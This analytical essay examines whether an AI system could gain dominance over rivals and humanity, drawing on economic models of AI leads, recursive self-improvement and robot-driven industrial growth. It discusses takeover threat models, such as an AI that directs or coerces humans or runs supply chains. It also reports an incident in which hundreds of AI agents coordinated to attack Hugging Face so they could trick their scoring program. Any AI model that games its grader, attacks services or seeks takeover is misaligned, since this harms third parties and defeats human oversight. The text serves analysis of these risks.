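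Robots may not be the only route. Cotra thinks very capable AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could require a new kind of technology and decades of development. Neither can offer much evidence, because nobody has built anything like it. Their wider debate is also an exchange of informed opinions, and Cotra wants someone to map how many people each part of AI production still needs.

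### Whether self-sufficiency is necessary

An AI system could probably dominate the others while still needing people to keep it running. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control while depending on humans for important physical tasks. In the debate with Lee, she describes people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse and doubts that a few thousand would be enough. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines cannot. Cotra says the number of people needed matters a great deal, because a system that needed only hundreds or thousands might manage with a small group it had coerced or won over.

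Another post in Planned Obsolescence gives a reason why an AI system might keep working with people even after it could survive without them. Today, output in every major sector of the economy would fall to zero if all the people were removed. Cotra calls the point at which machines could just barely continue by themselves "adequacy". "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase it. Suppose a system at the stage of adequacy breaks with people and keeps 5 per cent of its former output. A rival of the same size that keeps working with people would then produce twenty times as much. Until AI production reaches supremacy, a system that stops working with people would fall behind rivals that continue.

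Self-sufficiency also doesn't imply dominance by one system. Cotra's definition applies to a population of AIs, which could include several systems with different goals. One might run the mines, another the chip factories and a third the power stations. Together they could survive the loss of all humans, though none could survive without the others. To be resilient against its rivals, a system would have to control the whole supply chain or be able to replace any part that a rival withheld.

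### Control loss in large organisations

A large system also has to act as one system. Bostrom expected this to be easier for AI systems, because they could avoid many of the inefficiencies of human organisations and would have fewer problems with disloyal members. Wu explains that colleagues in a small group quickly notice someone who puts private interests first, but such behaviour is harder to spot in a large group, where other members may help to hide it if they benefit too. More levels of management also slow the flow of information. Wu thinks that every part of an AI system can share the goals of the whole, so that nothing goes to private gain and no part betrays the others.

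The economist Oliver Williamson modelled the problem in human organisations in 1967. In his model, each manager directs a fixed number of subordinates, and at each level only a fraction of the work serves the purposes of the level above. The losses compound with each level. If the fraction is 0.9 and there are five steps from top to bottom, only 59 per cent of the work at the bottom serves the purposes of the top level. If an AI system could raise the fraction to 0.999, the figure would be 99.5 per cent.

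But losses of this size would do little to help a smaller rival. If every manager has ten subordinates, another level multiplies the workforce by ten and the useful work by nine. So A, with ten times as many workers as B, would still get nine times as much useful work done. In Williamson's model, a firm's size is limited because it has to pay for all the work, including work that does not serve its purposes, and eventually another level costs more than it brings in. An AI system that pays for its electricity and chips could reach a similar limit, but wasted effort by some of its copies would not be enough on its own to create one.

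### Why copies might diverge

It would be a bigger problem if some copies worked against the others. Wu's claim that this could never happen assumes all the copies want the same thing, and identical copies may not. Suppose two copies of a model each want to finish their own task. If there is only enough computing power for one, they become rivals, even though they have the same software and the same kind of goal. Bostrom's reasoning is more convincing for goals that do not refer to the agent who has them, such as having as many paperclips as possible in the world. Two copies with that goal have no reason to care which of them gets the computing power, except that one might use it better.

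Copies can also change after they start running. An owner may retrain only some of them, and copies that learn from their work will learn different things in a bank than in a laboratory. A large system could regularly compare its copies and correct those that have drifted, but this would take time and computing power. It would also create another shared cause of failure, since a faulty correction would reach every copy.

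Size makes some of these problems worse. Extra copies make a system more likely to survive, but they also make it more likely that at least one copy will harm it, for instance by leaking its weights or plans to a rival. Suppose that each copy has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. With a hundred copies, the system has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a leak that year. With a thousand copies, the chance is 37 per cent, and with ten thousand it is less than one in ten thousand. If the copies behave alike, a leak is less likely than this calculation suggests, but many copies might leak at once if the circumstances that lead one to do so are common.

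The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour which arises in a particular situation may be correlated across copies, and that agents which are safe individually often do not form a safe group. An owner who tests one copy therefore learns less than it seems about what a thousand will do together.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

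The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence about how AI agents behave in large numbers. Many of the agents that communicated had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked, so that they could trick it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

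The group organised itself quickly. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others accepted these and passed parts of them on. The agents developed rules for asking others to hold off and for vetoing proposals. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over the job, and the first agent thanked it after returning.

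Many agents also helped the group even when this hurt their own work. To get results that would help the others, some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally did not try to free-ride on each other's work. At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the shared message board quickly joined in. This is far more cooperation than one would expect from Wu's account of human organisations, and nobody had designed the agents to work together this way.

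The agents still did not behave like one system with one set of goals. One that had first proposed a risky kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because the experiment might have hurt its score. Another tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, and a third pressed it to go ahead. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait. One proposed a high-stakes action and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one trusted a signature without checking it. A few had ethical objections, and one refused to take part in the attack.

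About 700 of the 1,200 agents that communicated joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and most never used the message board. Those that did were often already looking for a way to cheat, so they were more likely than average to welcome help. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material, and their data missed a small part of the activity. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can organise in large numbers without being told to, but weaker evidence that copies of a model normally would, since these agents faced the same obstacle and could all gain from the same solution.

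The group included agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and others running an unreleased OpenAI model, and they worked together although nobody had given them a common task. If a shared problem can unite agents that run different models, a large AI system cannot count on its copies to side with it in every dispute, because some of them might have more in common with a rival's copies.

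## When does a lead in AI grow instead of fading?

An AI system that survives attacks and holds together can still lose its lead as its technology spreads to rivals. A lead grows only if being ahead helps the leader more than copying helps the followers.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma, models this comparison mathematically. It has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc of countries. Both use AI that can do any job a person can. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead, and the question is whether the gap then closes or widens.

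### The equations

The model includes four gaps between the two economies. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is at its work, and the deployment gap is how much more AI the leader uses. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy needed to run the AI. The income gap follows from the other three.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of zero means the two economies are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so repeated doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold.

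If Δx is the technology gap, Δz the deployment gap, Δh the hardware gap and Δy the income gap, the equations are:

Yearly change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

Yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range RAND tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
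| λx | Effect of a technology lead on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for a deployment lead | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for a hardware lead | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves through use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

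A negative λ means the lead fades by itself as the follower catches up. At λ = −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. The leader learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so β multiplies the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. If the leader's deployment lead outgrows its hardware lead, the τ term slows deployment.

The income gap depends on how fast investment responds. If capital moves quickly, the gap is Δx + Δz when hardware is ample and Δx + Δh when it is scarce. If capital moves slowly, only about 70 per cent of a new advantage shows up in income at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds more factories and equipment. When hardware is ample, slow investment only delays the widening of the gap.

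### How a lead can feed itself

Once the head start has faded, the gaps depend only on the feedback between them. In the simplest case, λx is above zero, which means better AI helps the leader improve its AI still faster. RAND treats this as an intelligence explosion. The technology gap then grows by at least λx times its own size every year, because leads in deployment and hardware can only add to it.

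A lead can also grow when λx is negative and technology spreads to the follower. Suppose the leader has a deployment gap of 1. Learning from use adds β to the technology gap each year, while catch-up removes a fraction −λx of it, so the technology gap settles at β/−λx. Better technology then lets the leader deploy more AI. By the same reasoning, it supports a deployment gap of (β/−λx) × (ρ/−λz). If this is more than 1, the leader has more than it started with, and the next round adds more again. The condition for this "deployment flywheel" is therefore:

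βρ > λx·λz

When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use all the AI it would like to, and the loop has to go through hardware instead. A hardware gap of 1 supports a technology gap of β/−λx. Both raise income, and some of the income buys hardware. The extra income from hardware also pays for part of that hardware's own growth, which reduces the rate at which the hardware gap fades from −λh to −(λh + μ). If capital moves quickly, the gap widens when:

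βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

If chips are expensive and the leader earns more than the follower, it can buy capacity that the follower cannot afford. Because of this hardware reinvestment loop, a shortage of chips can protect the leader as well as the follower.

### Ample and scarce hardware

RAND gives several sets of example values. In the one it calls a "stable gap", every λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. In the "flywheel" example, every λ is −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1. The two conditions give these results, with the last column worked out for an economy where capital moves quickly:

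| Example | Hardware | Feedback | Fading | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | Ample | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Doubles about every 5 years |
| Stable gap | Scarce | 0.010 | 0.015 | Halves about every 32 years |
| Flywheel | Ample | 0.81 | 0.04 | Doubles about every year |
| Flywheel | Scarce | 0.09 | 0.02 | Doubles about every 4.5 years |

The "stable gap" is stable only because hardware runs short. With unlimited chips, the leader would pull away. But as it did, its hardware lead would grow to only about 30 per cent of its deployment lead, so hardware would soon run short. The gap then closes so slowly that it hardly changes over RAND's 20-year simulation. An AI system could therefore stay ahead for decades even after its lead stopped reinforcing itself.

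This result is also sensitive to how much the leader reinvests. If μ rose from 0.05 to 0.065, the gap would widen even with scarce hardware. The flywheel values are much further from the point where the outcome would change. With those values, the leader learns so much from use that the gap widens in both cases, although technology spreads to the follower faster than in the other example.

### The simulations

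Nobody knows the true values, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. It varied the length of the head start and ran half the simulations with fast capital and half with slow capital. The economies converged in about 20 per cent of runs. The leader reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital. At that gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

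In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. A self-reinforcing lead can therefore remain too small for dominance for a long time.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. The hardware loop produced another 80, and the flywheel without a hardware shortage produced only 2. The flywheel is rare because a leader that deploys more and more AI soon runs short of hardware. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others usually took longer.

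These shares depend partly on the range RAND chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. RAND drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 per cent of that range is above zero, where the gap is certain to widen whatever the other values are. If the range had been −0.50 to 0.30, only 37.5 per cent of draws would have made a widening gap certain. The simulations are more useful for comparing the routes than for estimating how likely each one is.

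The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. RAND starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. It then assumes that only the leader automates, that half of the software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying, so the leader gains about 0.5 a year on the follower. But this gain is constant, so it belongs with φ, whereas λx describes a gain that increases as the gap widens. The two are equal only when the technology gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The difference matters because a constant gain ends when the follower automates its research too, while a positive λx would keep the leader pulling away.

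The head starts are also large. With a two-year head start and average values for φ and ξ, the technology and deployment gaps each reach about 1 before any feedback. If capital moves quickly, the leader already has about seven times the follower's income. This helps explain why a longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how many runs converged.

### Intervening against the leader

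RAND also tested what the follower could do once the leader had five times as much income. The stronger of two policies, "full-stack denial", represents measures such as strict controls on advanced chips and the supply chains for new data centres. In the equations, the medium version reduces the leader's learning from use and its reinvestment in hardware by a fifth. It also makes hardware shortages more harmful and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02.

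Medium denial prevented only 6.2 per cent of the hundredfold gaps in runs with an intelligence explosion, but 67.5 per cent in runs without one. Where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of about one year with an explosion and five years without. Strong denial prevented 11.5 per cent with an explosion and 92.8 per cent without. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", restricts where the leader can sell and use its AI, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules. Its medium version prevented less than 1 per cent of hundredfold gaps with an explosion and 14.5 per cent without.

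The difference between explosive and other runs is partly due to the size of the interventions. If positive values of λx are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, lowering them all by 0.04 brings only 8 per cent of them to zero or below. A policy that cut λx further would do better, but RAND does not establish how much any real chip control would change it. The figures for runs without an explosion come from only about 80 cases. "Prevented" means only that the gap stayed below a hundredfold until year 20, though under medium denial most non-explosive gaps stayed below fiftyfold.

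Acting earlier generally helped. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of explosive hundredfold gaps if it began early enough, but this share fell quickly as the lead widened. If a government waits until it has proof that a lead is self-reinforcing, it may therefore have much less influence by then.

### Stronger catch-up

A follower may catch up faster when it is further behind, because it has more to copy. RAND leaves this effect out of its main equations but acknowledges that, with it, a gap that would otherwise widen forever would stop growing at some large size.

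The lead could settle at any size from modest to enormous. Suppose a technology gap grows by 10 per cent of its size each year, while copying, which strengthens as the gap widens, removes 5 per cent of the gap's square. The gap stops growing at 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's. If copying strengthened only a tenth as much, the gap would stop at 20, a ratio of almost half a billion. A self-reinforcing lead may therefore leave room for competition, and how much depends on how easily a follower can learn from a leader far ahead of it.

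The model also leaves out sudden events, such as B stealing A's AI model and closing the technology gap overnight. A would still have more hardware and more copies at work, so under the flywheel values a single theft would only delay A, which would then build a new lead. To stay level, B would need to keep stealing or copying A's improvements, or also close the hardware gap.

For similar reasons, a single episode of catching up is hard to interpret. RAND discusses the "DeepSeek moment", when a Chinese developer's model came close to the best American ones. This might mean that competitors tend to draw level, or only that something had temporarily blocked one route to dominance.

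### Whether AI research feeds on itself

A positive λx accounts for nearly all of RAND's hundredfold gaps, so the size of a gap depends heavily on whether AI makes AI research accelerate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating if AI developers had a fixed number of people and a fixed supply of chips.

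They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index increased research effort by at least 15 per cent. On their estimates, a 15 per cent increase in effort would eventually make AI algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which would add roughly one more point. Each point would then lead to another, and if the increase in effort were above 15 per cent, every round would bring more progress than the last.

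Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and reaching 15 per cent a point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

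This conclusion could easily change. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call their estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

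Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the feedback into two parts: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. Progress in neither is enough alone, because greater capability spreads a fixed supply of chips over more tasks, while greater efficiency still leaves tasks that only people can do, which slow down the rest. Any number of copies of a weak AI may be unable to do the work of one outstanding researcher, just as no number of first-year students could.

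Tadepalli estimates a return for each part, and both returns have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. This is better evidence than RAND's shares, because most of the ranges come from data on AI progress, but the near-even result depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress, which is badly measured. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had an intelligence explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

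Tadepalli's model can also be used to calculate how much a hardware lead helps with research. Suppose A and B have equally good software and the same number of human researchers. On the tasks AI can do, B's chips do ten times as much work as those researchers would, and A's do a hundred times as much. If AI can do half of all research tasks, A does only about 27 per cent more research than B, because both still need people to do the other half. If AI can do 99 per cent of tasks, A does about nine times as much. Ten times the hardware may therefore give a system little advantage in research until almost all tasks are automated, when the advantage becomes very large.

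This calculation covers only the chips that run AI researchers. Developers also need chips for experiments and training, so A's extra hardware could help earlier than the example suggests.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cites estimates of the return to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If AI R&D were fully automated, these estimates held and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

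Several things might get in the way. Data may run short in fields such as biology, where an AI system can't quickly check its own answers. Large training runs can also take three months or more. If experiments need more computing power as AI models grow, the limited evidence available suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed, because researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments. If experiments do become the bottleneck, progress would slow for everyone, but a system with ten times the hardware of its rivals could run more experiments than they could.

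### Signs from inside the companies

AI developers report that AI is doing a rapidly increasing share of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote code themselves, then pasted in short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could write whole files. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

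OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

None of this measures how much faster research is going. A company can spend more on AI because the tools are useful or because its staff are trying them out. AI can also write most of the code while people still make the decisions that limit progress. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

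Willison guesses that a steep rise in spending in late July came when OpenAI's staff gained access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the company was using its best model for research before its competitors could use it. This kind of private benefit could make λx positive. If a developer released every improvement immediately, its rivals would get much of the same benefit.

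### Shared and private acceleration

Faster AI progress does not necessarily favour the leader. Developers could accelerate together if they kept learning from one another, even if none could accelerate alone. λx is positive only if the leader keeps enough of the benefit to itself.

A fixed delay can still matter more as progress speeds up. Suppose B is always three months behind A. If AI ability doubles every year, A is 19 per cent more capable than B. If it doubles every month, A is eight times as capable, although B is still three months behind. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power if progress accelerated. This example does not show whether A could do anything decisive in three months with an eightfold advantage.

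A lead can also grow by bringing in money. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI earns more, which pays for more chips and data. This loop clearly operates in AI companies, whose revenue has typically grown about threefold a year. But investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, so a developer that is behind can keep buying chips as long as investors believe in it, and one that is ahead can lose its funding if they stop. Even a well-funded developer may not be able to add hardware quickly. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

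### From economies to AI systems

RAND's results apply to economies in which AI works reliably under human control. They would carry over to an AI system acting on its own goals only if that system received the benefits in each loop. It would have to spend the income from its work on its own hardware and improve from what its copies learned. An owner who collected that income could instead spend it on another model or pay it out as dividends.

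The research loop can widen a company's lead over every other developer without widening A's lead, because better AI usually arrives as a new model. If the company uses A to build a successor with the same goals, the successor counts as the same AI system, and A's lead grows too. If training gives the successor different goals, A has helped to build another rival, which will probably take over A's chips.

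## Could an AI-run physical economy outgrow all its rivals?

RAND's model compares one leader with one follower. To dominate all its rivals through growth, a leader would have to become larger than all of them combined. It might then never need to attack anyone, because its rivals could keep everything they own and still become too small by comparison to matter. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

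### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries today grow roughly exponentially, so a larger economy does not pull away just by being larger. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work people do. A country can't manufacture people, but it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. Together with the feedback that economies already have, he expects this loop to make growth faster and faster. He illustrates it with an equation:

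Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, and Y(t) is its output after t years. Its yearly growth rate at any moment is a constant k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Davidson gives no value for k. With k = 0.02, an economy A that starts at 1.0 and an economy B that starts at 0.8 would develop like this:

| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio | A's growth rate | B's growth rate |
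|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2% | 1.6% |
| 45 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 20% | 5.7% |
| 49 | 50 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 100% | 7.4% |

If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, A would still be 1.25 times as large as B. Under the equation, A's output becomes infinite in year 50. That is impossible, so the equation can only describe growth until something limits it.

B follows the same path as A, 12.5 years later, and this fixed delay makes A larger relative to B as growth speeds up. In Davidson's example, the leader is 50 per cent larger than its follower, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. The argument therefore depends on economies doubling at least every couple of years.

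### Trade and foreign suppliers

The equation treats each economy as self-contained, but countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world on its own, the other countries could trade among themselves and would together form the larger economy. Davidson concludes in his Forethought essay that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

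He thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A group of countries could also reach it together. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5 per cent of world output.

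A bare majority would be only a small head start, though. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc that started with 51 per cent of the world economy would have to grow to more than 1,200 times today's world economy before it was 99 times as large as everyone else combined. A bloc that started with 60 per cent would have to reach only about 120 times today's world economy. These figures are the same for any value of k.

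No country makes everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that lost access to them would have to work out how to make them itself. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut everybody's output to a third. But the leading country would still have more than half of what remained, and it could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year or faster. Other countries would know this, so the leader might be able to negotiate trade on terms that let it keep increasing its lead. It could also gradually reduce its dependence on trade.

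This reply assumes that everyone loses about equally. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and the others have 40. If ending trade cuts the leader's output by two thirds and the others' by only one third, the leader falls to 20 per cent of the original total and the others to about 27. The leader would lose its majority, so its threat to stop trading would not be credible. Its share of output may therefore matter less than which side makes the things that are hardest to replace.

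### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Copying may be especially easy in AI. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, included a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Followers can also buy access to a leader's model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

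A leader with a majority could overcome the problem of foreign suppliers by accepting a temporary loss, but to prevent copying, it would have to keep interfering with its own companies for as long as they traded. If an American company sells robots to a German manufacturer, both profit. The sale also reduces the American share of future output, but neither company bears that loss. The government would have to block many such sales, which would make the country poorer in the meantime. Davidson doubts Americans would want to exclude other democracies for this purpose.

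Davidson also expects most of the new machinery to be outside the leading country, because American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are elsewhere. For example, if an American system taught workers in a German factory to build robots, those robots and any robots they built would be in Germany. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this would be most likely if the United States and its allies extended their export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power.

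An AI system acting on its own goals would not have to restrain competing companies if its copies stayed united. But it would still want to use the German factory, and German tax inspectors and police could reach the robots there.

The last objection Davidson considers is that a group that successfully breaks away could itself split. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of the economy outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody break away in the first place. Davidson replies that some groups would take the risk, as people who stage coups do, and that others might use AI to make binding promises never to split again. He finds it more persuasive that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. A single AI system could split in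 a similar way if its copies stopped sharing the same goals.

### Robots that build factories

Davidson's argument depends on how fast machines can produce more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a process in which robots build factories that build more and better robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to start after an intelligence explosion and move more slowly, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new model immediately but would need years to build millions of robots.

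In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Manual workers might become twice as productive if they all worked as well as the best ones, better organisation might triple firms' output, and people leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains may count some twice, because part of what makes a firm well organised is that its workers are productive.

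The second stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making robots. No single robot would have to copy itself, because a large network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on. In the third stage, atomic-scale machines would build almost anything. Small things generally take less time to build, which is why bacteria multiply faster than animals. But there is no working example of atomic-scale machines that could rebuild an economy.

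Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, who in 2022 used buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they produced that year. If they had produced only more buildings and equipment, they could have doubled their stock in about two years, and good management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate is based on a $100,000 robot that works day and night. It might do $240,000 worth of work a year and so pay for itself in five months, though having to build new factories quickly would lengthen this considerably. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of roughly a year, although they also write at one point that it could be a few years.

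In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from better data. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one uses. Binder uses the 2017 tables to calculate how fast all the industries needed for growth could expand together if robots replaced the workers and the economy reinvested everything it produced. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change this, because they are a small part of total output.

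The calculation assumes that AI able to do people's mental work could also operate machines well enough to replace their physical work. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks for hands. These examples are a good answer to the worry that robots need perfect hands, but they don't address Timothy B. Lee's doubts about how long robots can run before they need repair.

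### Why fast growth alone is not enough

The growth in Binder's result would transform the world, but it is exponential, so A would stay 1.25 times as large as B. The larger economy would increase its relative lead only if an economy's growth rate rose with its size.

In an automated economy, better technology could produce this effect. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots became twice as easy to make, their numbers would grow twice as fast. They guess, from how costs fell in other industries as production increased, that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times to make robots twice as easy to make. If it took three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubled once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After a little more than five years, there would be 512 times as many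 robots. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or even days, similar to those of rats and fruit flies in good conditions.

A would pull away from B because it had built more robots and learned more from building them. If B could learn the same lessons by buying A's robots or hiring its engineers, both would speed up together. The industrial explosion therefore makes an existing lead more valuable, but that lead can still shrink if knowledge spreads to rivals.

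A could also outgrow B by consuming less. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. If A reinvested everything and B reinvested half, A would be 16 times as large as B after ten years, even if they started at the same size and always had the same technology. People want to use some of their economy's output for houses, meals and medical care. An AI system acting on its own goals might not use output this way, so it could outgrow rivals that still served human owners. Binder expects competition to push owners towards reinvesting most of their output anyway, which would reduce this advantage.

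A's initial investment from the old economy matters less. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a technical companion to Binder's essay, models an automated sector that starts with investment from ordinary businesses. More investment makes the sector larger at every later date but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

### Materials, energy, land and construction

Binder doubts that minerals would stop the process. Mining is only about 1 per cent of the automated economy's output, so even a large increase in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

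Energy and land set a more distant limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots, if each used about as much energy as a human body. Solar panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover about a quarter of the Earth's surface to supply that much power, an area nearly as large as all the land. A leader would run out of space in its own territory long before it had that many robots. It would then have to buy, rent or conquer more land, or let followers with plenty of land catch up.

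Construction is a more immediate problem. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision gears for the robots' joints, which is currently enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else used the gears.

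These estimates assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they are a better guide to the start of an industrial explosion than to its later speed. Binder also expects a slow start. He estimates that total economic production would take several years to double, while electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Human workers might even move into factories during the boom.

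The country that leads in AI may not be the one that builds fastest. Denain and Rivière find that building a new factory can take six to nine months in China but two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant in the West might take six to ten months. If output doubled every year, a 15-month delay would leave the slower builder less than half the size of an otherwise equal rival. An AI system with better software could therefore lose ground to a rival with access to Chinese suppliers.

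### Economists' doubts

*AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu, reports that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. That is roughly in line with the effect of earlier general-purpose technologies. Binder objects that one widely cited analysis, which put AI's contribution to American output at about 1 per cent over a decade, essentially assumed AI would stay as capable as it was in 2023. If he is right, the estimate is little guide to an economy in which AI can do all human work.

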